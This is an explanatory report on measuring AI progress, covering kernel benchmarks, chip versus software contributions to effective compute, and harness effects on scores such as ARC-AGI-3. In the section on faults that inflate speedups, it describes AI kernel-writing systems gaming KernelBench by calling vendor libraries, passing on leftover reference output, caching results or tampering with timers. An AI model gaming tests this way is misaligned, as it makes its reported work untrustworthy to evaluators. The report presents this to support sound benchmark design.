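| Measure of the new kernel | Baseline of 100 microseconds | Baseline of 70 microseconds |
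|---|---|---|
| Speedup over baseline | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| CANN Bench score | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Limit ÷ running time | 67% | 67% |

When the software baseline changes, the CANN Bench score changes less than the speedup does, because only half of the scale depends on that baseline. Gao and colleagues plan to update their baselines, so scores from different versions won't be strictly comparable. Of the three measures, only the limit divided by the running time is unaffected by a new baseline.

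The overall score also needs careful interpretation, because a correct kernel that is no faster than the existing one gets 75 out of 100. That total is made up of 20 points for code that compiles, 30 for correct answers and 25 of the 50 available for speed.

A hardware limit assumes that every unit runs at full speed and that all the work overlaps perfectly. Real kernels can't quite reach that limit, and some operations will fall further short than others even after expert tuning.

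### Faults that inflate speedups

Some errors come from careless timing. In a widely shared 2024 benchmark, the MI300X multiplied matrices at close to the H100's speed. Patel and colleagues found that the benchmark didn't clear the chip's fast internal memory between runs, so later runs could reuse data already stored there. It also reported the fastest run instead of the median.

AI systems that write kernels can also exploit a benchmark's rules, since they're often rewarded for a high score. In KernelBench, a popular test for NVIDIA chips, some submissions called NVIDIA's own library instead of doing the calculation themselves. Others did nothing and passed because the memory for their output still held the correct answer from the reference program. Gao and colleagues also guard against kernels that store earlier results, move the work to another processor or tamper with the timer.

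Testing only one input size allows a narrower kind of cheating, because a kernel can be fast for that size and slow or wrong for others. CANN Bench has 20 public test cases for each operation, with plans to keep another 80 secret. At least half of the public cases use sizes that don't divide evenly into the blocks that suit the chip.

Patel and colleagues warn that a wrongly configured server can produce tokens very quickly and still give useless answers. The accuracy check they added to InferenceX exposed faults in one way of running attention for gpt-oss. The check uses easy school mathematics problems, so it could miss smaller accuracy losses from storing numbers in fewer bits.

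A hardware limit helps catch some of these faults. If a kernel appears to run faster than the chip physically can, either the limit or the measurement is wrong, and CANN Bench flags the result for review. A benchmark that reports only speedups over existing software has no such limit to check against, so it can miss physically impossible results.

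## Linking faster chips to more capable models

A faster chip leads to better answers only if a company uses it to train a better model or to run more computation on each question.

Training a better model usually takes more training compute, which is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, describe Colossus, a system owned by the AI company xAI, as the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. It had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips with a combined peak rate of 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second in a 16-bit format. For large training runs, the researchers assume a utilisation of 40 percent. Suppose xAI had used the whole machine for 100 days, a duration invented for this example:

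2.0 × 10²⁰ × 0.40 × 8.64 million seconds = 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations

Replacing every chip with a GB200 would multiply this total by 2.5 if utilisation stayed the same. Running the old chips for 250 days would have the same effect. Better utilisation, such as the H100's 1.6-fold gain from software in 2024, raises training compute in the same way.

Real training runs have used much less than a whole machine of this size. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

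### How much better chips contributed

The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025. Pilz and colleagues attribute this almost equally to more chips and faster chips. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI's Frymire, which found that the largest training runs became 1.4 times as long each year.

| | Growth per year | Share of total (logarithmic) |
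|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.6x | 37% |
| Faster chips | 1.6x | 37% |
| Longer runs | 1.4x | 26% |
| Together | 3.6x | 100% |

Training compute for the largest models actually grew faster, at 4.2 times a year. The difference arises because the first two rows cover systems of all owners in a 16-bit format. Company-owned systems, measured in the fastest format their chips support, grew 3.0 times a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives 4.2. Faster chips therefore accounted for between a third and two-fifths of the growth. The split has no row for utilisation because the researchers assume it is 40 percent throughout.

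The 1.6-fold yearly gain also partly reflects a change in which chips buyers chose. Across all AI chips, 16-bit performance grew only 1.38-fold a year. Owners of the leading systems mostly bought the best chips available, so the average performance of their chips rose faster than the market's.

Faster chips also cost more. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, but their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.9). On that basis, better hardware accounts for 30 percent of the growth in performance and higher spending for 70 percent.

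All these rates come from incomplete data. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

A new chip also takes time to affect training. The A100 became prominent in 2021 but did not become the most common chip in the dataset until 2023. The H100 spread in 2023 and made up more than half of total performance by July 2024.

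### Two ways to estimate software progress

Effective compute combines training compute with software progress. If effective compute grows twelvefold, a company using the old methods would need 12 times the original training compute to produce a model as capable as the new one.

Nobody trains that hypothetical model, so researchers have to estimate the efficiency gain from models that do exist. They do this in two ways.

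One way to measure software progress is to choose a score and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. If the record falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations in a year, software progress at that score is tenfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate trend line for each capability level.

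The median trend was 16 times a year, and the weighted average was 57 times, which is rounded up in the title. But the trends at individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and the highest comes from six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average would fall to about 25, so the median is the safer figure.

A commenter on the post argued that the high estimates came from two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The commenter withdrew the claim after a rerun without them still gave a median of 16 and an average of 44. Other objections remain, including that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer.

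This method also measures catch-up, meaning how few resources others need to match an existing capability. Followers know the goal is achievable and can train on a leading model's output. A laboratory trying to build the most capable model so far has neither advantage, so software progress at the frontier may be slower.

The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI models, including those that set no record. The equation estimates how much capability rises with training compute, and how much it rises with release date when compute stays the same. Dividing the second effect by the first converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in compute. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the weights are 0.159 for each year and 0.154 for each unit of the logarithm of compute. One year of better methods therefore raised capability about as much as multiplying compute by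 2.8 (e^(0.159 ÷ 0.154)). The paper's headline estimate is slightly lower, with the compute needed for the same performance halving every nine months, or falling by a factor of 2.5 each year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of 8 to 1.4.

For language models, either method needs a capability measure that works across many years, because models soon reach the top of each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chose the values that best fit this equation:

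expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

### How fast is software progress?

Epoch AI collected the estimates for language models in its newsletter. The table shows the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls in a year.

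| Source | Method | Estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues, main approach | Statistical model | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Ho and colleagues, alternative fit | Statistical model | 20x | 7x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | Least compute | 10x | 2x–400x |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Least compute and earlier studies | 20x | 2x–200x |
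| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x |

Some of the ranges are 95 percent intervals, the last two are 80 percent intervals, and others show how much results varied between groups of models. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Epoch AI's best guess also includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. There is little public data on how much compute companies spend on post-training, so this part of the guess is especially uncertain.

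With training compute growing by 4.2 times a year, the estimate of software progress largely determines how much credit the chips get:

| Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute | Share from software | Share from faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8.4x | 33% | 22% |
| 10x | 42x | 62% | 13% |
| 50x | 210x | 73% | 9% |

These logarithmic shares assume that chips improve by a factor of 1.6 each year. The rest of the growth comes mainly from more chips and longer runs. Even with the slowest software progress in the table, faster chips account for less than a quarter of the growth in effective compute.

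Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete provides a rough check. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that software accounts for 46 percent of this growth and uses a range of 31 to 71 percent. This range is close to the one in the table, though it depends on some of the same uncertain compute figures.

### When laboratories have different software

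Most statistical models assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimates of software progress, pointed out that this assumption can badly distort the result.

Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Laboratory A uses ten times the compute of laboratory B, and its software is also ten times as efficient, so it scores 20 points higher. A researcher who assumes their software is equally efficient concludes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. A year later, B uses ten times its old compute, makes its software ten times as efficient and gains 20 points. The researcher credits the whole gain to compute and finds no software progress.

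The error can also make software's contribution look too large. If A's software were about a third as efficient as B's, A would score only 5 points higher, and ten times the compute would seem to add 5 points. The researcher would then attribute 15 of B's 20 points to software. At 5 points for every factor of ten, that would imply a thousandfold improvement in software, when the true improvement is tenfold.

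In Epoch AI's newsletter, the writer accepts the criticism despite having co-authored one of the studies it applies to, and says true growth could be as much as nine times slower than that study found. Whitfill's own estimate with two colleagues was still growth by a factor of 3 a year, with a range from 2 to 40.

Tracking the least compute needed to reach a given capability avoids assuming equal software, but differences between laboratories still affect the result. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, took about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. More likely, OpenAI's methods were already more efficient than xAI's when Grok 4 came out.

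### Gains that grow with scale

Some of the measured progress in software may come from using old ideas with more compute, although estimates of this progress are often taken as the speed at which researchers find new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this by removing improvements from a small modern language model one at a time. Most of them reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9, so they partly overlapped.

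Switching from the LSTM to the transformer saved more compute as the target got harder. Researchers trained both at several sizes and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. If the trend is extended to the training budgets of 2023, the switch alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

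Rebalancing model size and data also helps more at larger scale. Developers once put most additional compute into larger models. Later work, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The researchers estimated the gain from rebalancing at 3.7 times for a 2023 budget. Improvements that work equally well at any scale multiply the gain by only another 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360 times.

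The transformer accounts for 72 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that it contributed a factor of about 7, or only about 20 percent of all gains from algorithms. Both studies found that the transformer was important, but they differ on how much everything else contributed.

If the gain from an idea grows with compute, measured software progress depends on which old method serves as the reference. For example, a company could make no new discoveries and train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by 63 percent a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at about 2 times, so software progress measured against the ordinary transformer would be zero.

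The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the large models of 2023, so the result depends on how far the trend continues at larger sizes. Researchers have put much less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total of 3,360 is about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier study's 22,000. Better data and untested ideas could explain the difference.

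### The case for better data

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, new algorithms alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

The newsletter's partial answer comes from Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress came from data. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now select and rewrite text, and generate new examples of tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Capabilities kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little, which fits this explanation better than one that depends on greater scale.

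Part of the apparent saving comes from the way researchers count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Studies usually count only the small model's compute, so this appears as a gain of more than thirty times, even though someone had to train BERT first. Distillation also doesn't by itself produce a model more capable than the larger one.

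The evidence for data isn't conclusive either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency. This doesn't rule out large gains from newer, generated data, but some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and generated data still found very fast progress. Both explanations are probably partly right, but no experiment has yet measured them together at the scale of a leading model.

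### Why the split between chips and software isn't clean

If software gains grow with compute, chips and software interact in the same way as the upgrades in the two-by-two table. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives enough figures to fill in such a table for effective compute. Better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20 at 10¹⁶ operations, but they reduced it by a factor of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which was typical for a notable model in 2023.

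| | Old methods | 2023 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 1 | 20 |
| 1.3 × 10²² operations | 1.3 million | 4.4 billion |

The interaction factor is 168 (3,360 ÷ 20). Software's share of the logarithmic gain is 13 percent if it is counted first and 37 percent if it is counted last. A study that measures software progress only on large models reports the higher figure, which credits software with the entire interaction.

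A new chip can therefore raise effective compute by more than its speed suggests. Averaged over this range, each doubling of compute also made the new methods about 1.3 times as efficient relative to the old ones, so effective compute was multiplied by about 2.6. This extra gain is relative to the LSTM, so a company that already uses transformers only doubles its effective compute when it doubles its compute.

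If the supply of chips stops growing, a forecast that extends software progress of 10 times a year would be too high, because some of that progress came from larger training runs. New methods could also become harder to find, since some look useful only in large experiments. Gains from better data might continue, at least if they depend less on scale.

### Cheaper inference

Chips can also improve answers after training. If a new chip halves the cost of each token, a company can serve a model that needs twice as much arithmetic per token, or let the same model reason for twice as long, at the old price. Either change can raise the score without more training compute.

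The fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score gives some idea of how much chips contribute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the cheapest available price per token by the number of tokens it used for a whole benchmark. The token count matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. They then kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and estimated how fast the price fell for a fixed score.

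Their calculation has three steps, shown here for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for a set of competition mathematics problems in the style of the American AIME exam:

| Yearly fall in price for the same score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2x | 3.3x |

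Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. The second row therefore excludes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins. For the third row, Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware for a given performance gets 30 percent cheaper every year. They attribute the remaining fall in price, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

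On GPQA Diamond, cheaper hardware accounts for 21 percent of the total fall in price on a logarithmic scale, and better algorithms account for 70 percent. On AIME, the shares are lower, at 15 and 48 percent, because shrinking margins had a larger effect.

The hardware adjustment is slightly uncertain. The title of the Epoch AI analysis behind it gives the trend as a 30 percent yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which is a fall in cost of only 23 percent. Using 23 percent would raise the result on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5 times. The choice of models matters much more. When the researchers included all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, the adjusted price on GPQA Diamond didn't fall at all.

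"Algorithms" is also a broad label for the remaining threefold fall, which includes gains from the software stack as well as from better models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate next to the 3x a year for pre-training and a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The similar numbers don't confirm each other, because the price study measures the cost of using a model and the pre-training estimate the cost of making one.

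Tadepalli combines the price-based estimate with three estimates based on training to get a factor of 2.5 per year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. His paper asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate by itself. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all his other inputs combined.

Although the price of any given score fell, the best scores became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the top models were larger and reasoned for longer. Cheaper hardware accounted for only a small part of the extra computing. For example, if hardware costs fell by 30 percent while spending tripled, the amount of computing would rise about 4.3-fold, and higher spending would account for roughly three-quarters of that increase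 on a logarithmic scale.

Higher spending explains much of the progress on some tests. Among the best-value models, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with the price held constant. The same adjustment made less difference on AIME, reducing the annual rise from 2.6 to 2.2.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A model's capability depends on more than the chips used to train it. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Yet on the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the difference is about a year of progress.

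The comparison makes that progress look faster than it was, because OpenAI already had a more capable model than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 answered without a long reasoning phase, and the earlier reasoning model o1 had already scored 2.28. OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model released before GPT-5, scored 2.51. GPT-5's lead over o3 equals only about three months of progress.

Reasoning probably explains much of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's newsletter lists an estimate that reasoning raised early reasoning models' scores on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. If GPT-5 had used half the training compute of GPT-4.5 (a ratio invented for illustration), a gain of that size would still have given it five times GPT-4.5's effective compute.

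The result shows that more training compute doesn't always produce a better model, but chips may still have contributed in other ways. GPT-5 generates many more tokens when it reasons, and cheaper inference makes this affordable. Large earlier training runs may have helped too. According to the newsletter, there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case some of GPT-4.5's compute would have benefited later models without being counted in their totals. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, so it became useful only after years of growth in training compute.

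## Separating a model from the program that runs it

A model's test score also depends on its harness, the program that connects the model to the task. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7 percent on a test in a basic harness and 99.9 percent on the same test in another. If a company releases a new model and a new harness together, comparing the new product with the old one makes the harness's effect look like part of the model's.

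### How a harness raises a score

Tools handle work that language models do badly. A model may get a digit wrong when it multiplies two long numbers in text, but it can instead write a line of code for the harness to run. In programming tasks, the harness can also run tests and return the error messages, so the model can correct a faulty fix before submitting it.

Context management determines what the model can see. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it remembers nothing from earlier requests unless someone supplies it again. On a long task, the harness has to drop or summarise older material, and if it loses a useful discovery, the model has to make that discovery again.

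Retries help most when something can check the answers. If a model solves a problem in 30 percent of independent attempts, five attempts include at least one correct solution 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and a good test can pick it out. Without such a check, the harness can choose the most common answer. If there is only one possible wrong answer, doing this with five attempts raises a 60 percent success rate to 68 percent but lowers a 40 percent rate to 32 percent.

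A harness can also search, by having the model propose several next steps and continuing with the most promising one. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, uses a search harness called Triframe (METR, 2026). Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

### Running both models in both harnesses

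The two-by-two design also works for models. The evaluator runs both the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, on the same tasks and with the same limits on tokens, time and attempts.

The token limit has to cover every copy of the model, including those that only rate or judge answers. If a new harness makes ten attempts and the old one makes one, the difference in their scores reflects the extra attempts rather than the harness's design. A fairer comparison gives the old harness ten attempts too and chooses its answer by a simple vote.

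The machines used to run a test also affect its results. Anthropic tested this by running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources. Under a strict limit, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, gives results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on games that aren't public. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

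| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
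| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses run at the maximum setting, the second adds 35.9 points. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little because ARC Prize scores a single run instead of averaging several.

The harnesses differ in what they retain between requests. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and to condense long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. The gain probably comes from better memory rather than tools, because ARC Prize doesn't let models run code by default. It doesn't come from higher spending either, since the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent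 fewer tokens and finished 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter.

Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter. If that setting turns hidden reasoning off, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from how the harness handles the conversation.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that an AI with human-level generality should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra's 62.7 percent is therefore evidence of how it compares with other models when each has to keep its own notes, while its Provider Adapter score is evidence of what a customer can get from it with OpenAI's memory features switched on.

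The same interface doesn't suit every model equally well, though. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available. A harness that discards this reasoning puts them in unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable for anyone who wants to predict how its products perform.

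The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a new one. If the change of model is counted first, 55 of the 92 points between the two scores came with the new model and 37 with the new harness.

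Counting the harness first requires Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the same games, which ARC Prize's comparison doesn't include. In a similar OpenAI test on the 25 public games, preserved reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. If Sol gained the same 25 points on the non-public games, the harness would account for 27 percent of the total when counted first, compared with 40 percent when counted second. The 27 percent figure is only a rough estimate because the two sets of games differ in difficulty.

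Strands Agents, the project behind an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16 percent. Even if the figure is right, it can't show that Opus 5 is as capable as Astra, because the two models ran in different harnesses.

### A higher score from existing models

ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation and has two guesses at the result for a new grid. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that combines three existing models and reached 72.9 percent in February 2026, then the highest verified score. ARC Prize (2025) gives the figure for Gemini 3 Pro on its own, and the others come from Land's list:

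| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's abstract gives 54.0 percent as a standalone model's score, but it is the score of Poetiq's system. Compared with GPT-5.2, the best single model in Land's system, the harness added 20 points at about 20 times the cost. Part of that cost came from failed requests to OpenAI's service. On the public puzzles, Land's system scored 76.1 percent at $19.69 per puzzle, about ten times the cost of GPT-5.2 alone.

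The system produces up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle. Some come from a text version of the grids, some from a picture and some from programs that the models write. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each review all the candidates with their reasoning and select the two they rate highest, and a points system selects the final guesses.

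Land's records from the public puzzles show where the gain came from. They contain 167 test grids:

| | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| Vote among the candidates | 120 |
| Judges choose among the candidates | 127 |
| Judges may also combine candidates into a new answer | 128 |
| At least one candidate is correct | 144 |

A simple vote would have solved 72 percent of the grids. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent on a different set of puzzles, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the gain came from producing many varied candidates. The judges added a little more for 13 percent of the cost, and were most useful when the models made the same mistake. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer and 8 gave another, but the judges still picked the only correct candidate.

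A full run of the system costs about $2,400. Land didn't test GPT-5.2 alone with the same budget for repeated attempts and a vote among the answers, so the benefit of mixing models and formats remains uncertain.

Poetiq's result measures the effect of a harness more cleanly because the model stayed the same. The score rose by 23 points, but each puzzle cost 38 times as much. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 alone came within about a point of Poetiq's score at a sixteenth of the price. An expensive harness can therefore show early what the next model will do for less money.

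### Why some harnesses make little difference

Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are also harnesses, and their makers have tuned them for their own models. METR tested whether they give models a longer time horizon than its general-purpose harnesses do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

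METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. METR then resampled the results many times to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

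Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses. METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case it needed more, and the preliminary result barely changed. Other explanations remain possible. METR's versions of the commercial tools were somewhat rough, and a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in that harness. People also normally supervise these tools, but the test had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help.

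A model can get similar scores in different harnesses while using very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Other coding tests show larger effects on the score. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Its review of the benchmark concludes that the harness matters as much as the model's own abilities. On GPQA Diamond, where the model only answers multiple-choice questions, Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with gpt-oss, and the differences in score were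 small enough to be chance.

These results are consistent if harnesses matter mainly when they remove an obstacle. ReAct and Claude Code both let a capable model run commands and see the results, so further refinements add little. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in whether the model keeps what it has learned, which is critical in a long game. Epoch AI also finds that harnesses have more effect on weaker models, perhaps because stronger ones can work around a poor design. But Astra's large gain shows that a lack of memory can hold back even a strong model.

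### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 50 percent, and a new harness raises this to 60 percent. If a model without the harness would need 5 × 10²⁴ training operations to score 60 percent, the harness's compute-equivalent gain is 5. The calculation assumes that developers use the training compute as efficiently as possible in both cases.

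Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and often could give only a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching the model to use the tools took only about 0.1 percent of its original training compute. LATS, a harness that searches through possible solutions, had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but each answer cost about 80 times as much to produce.

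The gains applied to particular tasks. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at that skill but no gain on many other language tests. A gain of 20 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make a model as useful as one with 20 times the training compute. Some of the techniques also changed the model through extra training, so their gains didn't come only from the harness.

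The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to reason and use tools, so part of what had to be added then is now built into the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined newer harnesses using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

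That result depends on the comparison, which was mostly between specialised harnesses and one general-purpose harness. The effect also varied between models. On GAIA, a test of research tasks for AI assistants, the same change improved some models and made others worse. On a set of scientific programming tasks, it consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. A single compute-equivalent gain can't describe a harness that helps some models and hurts others, and the ranking of models can also change with the harness.

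### Why launch-day scores can be too low

Elicitation is the effort to find out what a model can do at its best. An evaluator may try several harnesses, give the model more tokens and read its failed attempts to see what went wrong. On launch day, evaluators have had little time for this, and the service that runs the model may still have faults.

When Epoch AI ran open models through different companies' services, the services did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Some returned empty answers or cut answers off early. One ignored the reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120b, so the model scored the same at all three levels. The interface used to send requests can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

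OpenAI found its problem with Sol in a similar way. The low scores surprised its researchers, who read the records of the games and saw that the harness discarded all private reasoning after each action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings nearly tripled the score and reduced the number of tokens Sol wrote to a sixth, without any change to the model.

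A score that rises after launch therefore doesn't show that the model has improved. An evaluator can check by keeping the launch-day harness and running it again later. If the old harness still gives the old score and a new one gives a higher score, the new harness explains the gain. If the old harness also gives a higher score than it did at launch, the provider has changed the model or repaired the service.

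Changes to the evaluator's harness can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after a major upgrade in February 2026 to its harness, test environments and token limits. Epoch AI retested key models and left the older results out of its main chart. Joining the two series would have made the upgrade look like progress in AI.

### When a harness fits only one test

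Elicitation can also produce a program that does well on one benchmark and little else, if a developer keeps adjusting the harness until that benchmark score rises. ARC Prize described the harnesses behind the best ARC-AGI-2 results in 2025 as specific to their domain. Gundlach and colleagues warn of the same problem with the specialised harnesses in their data.

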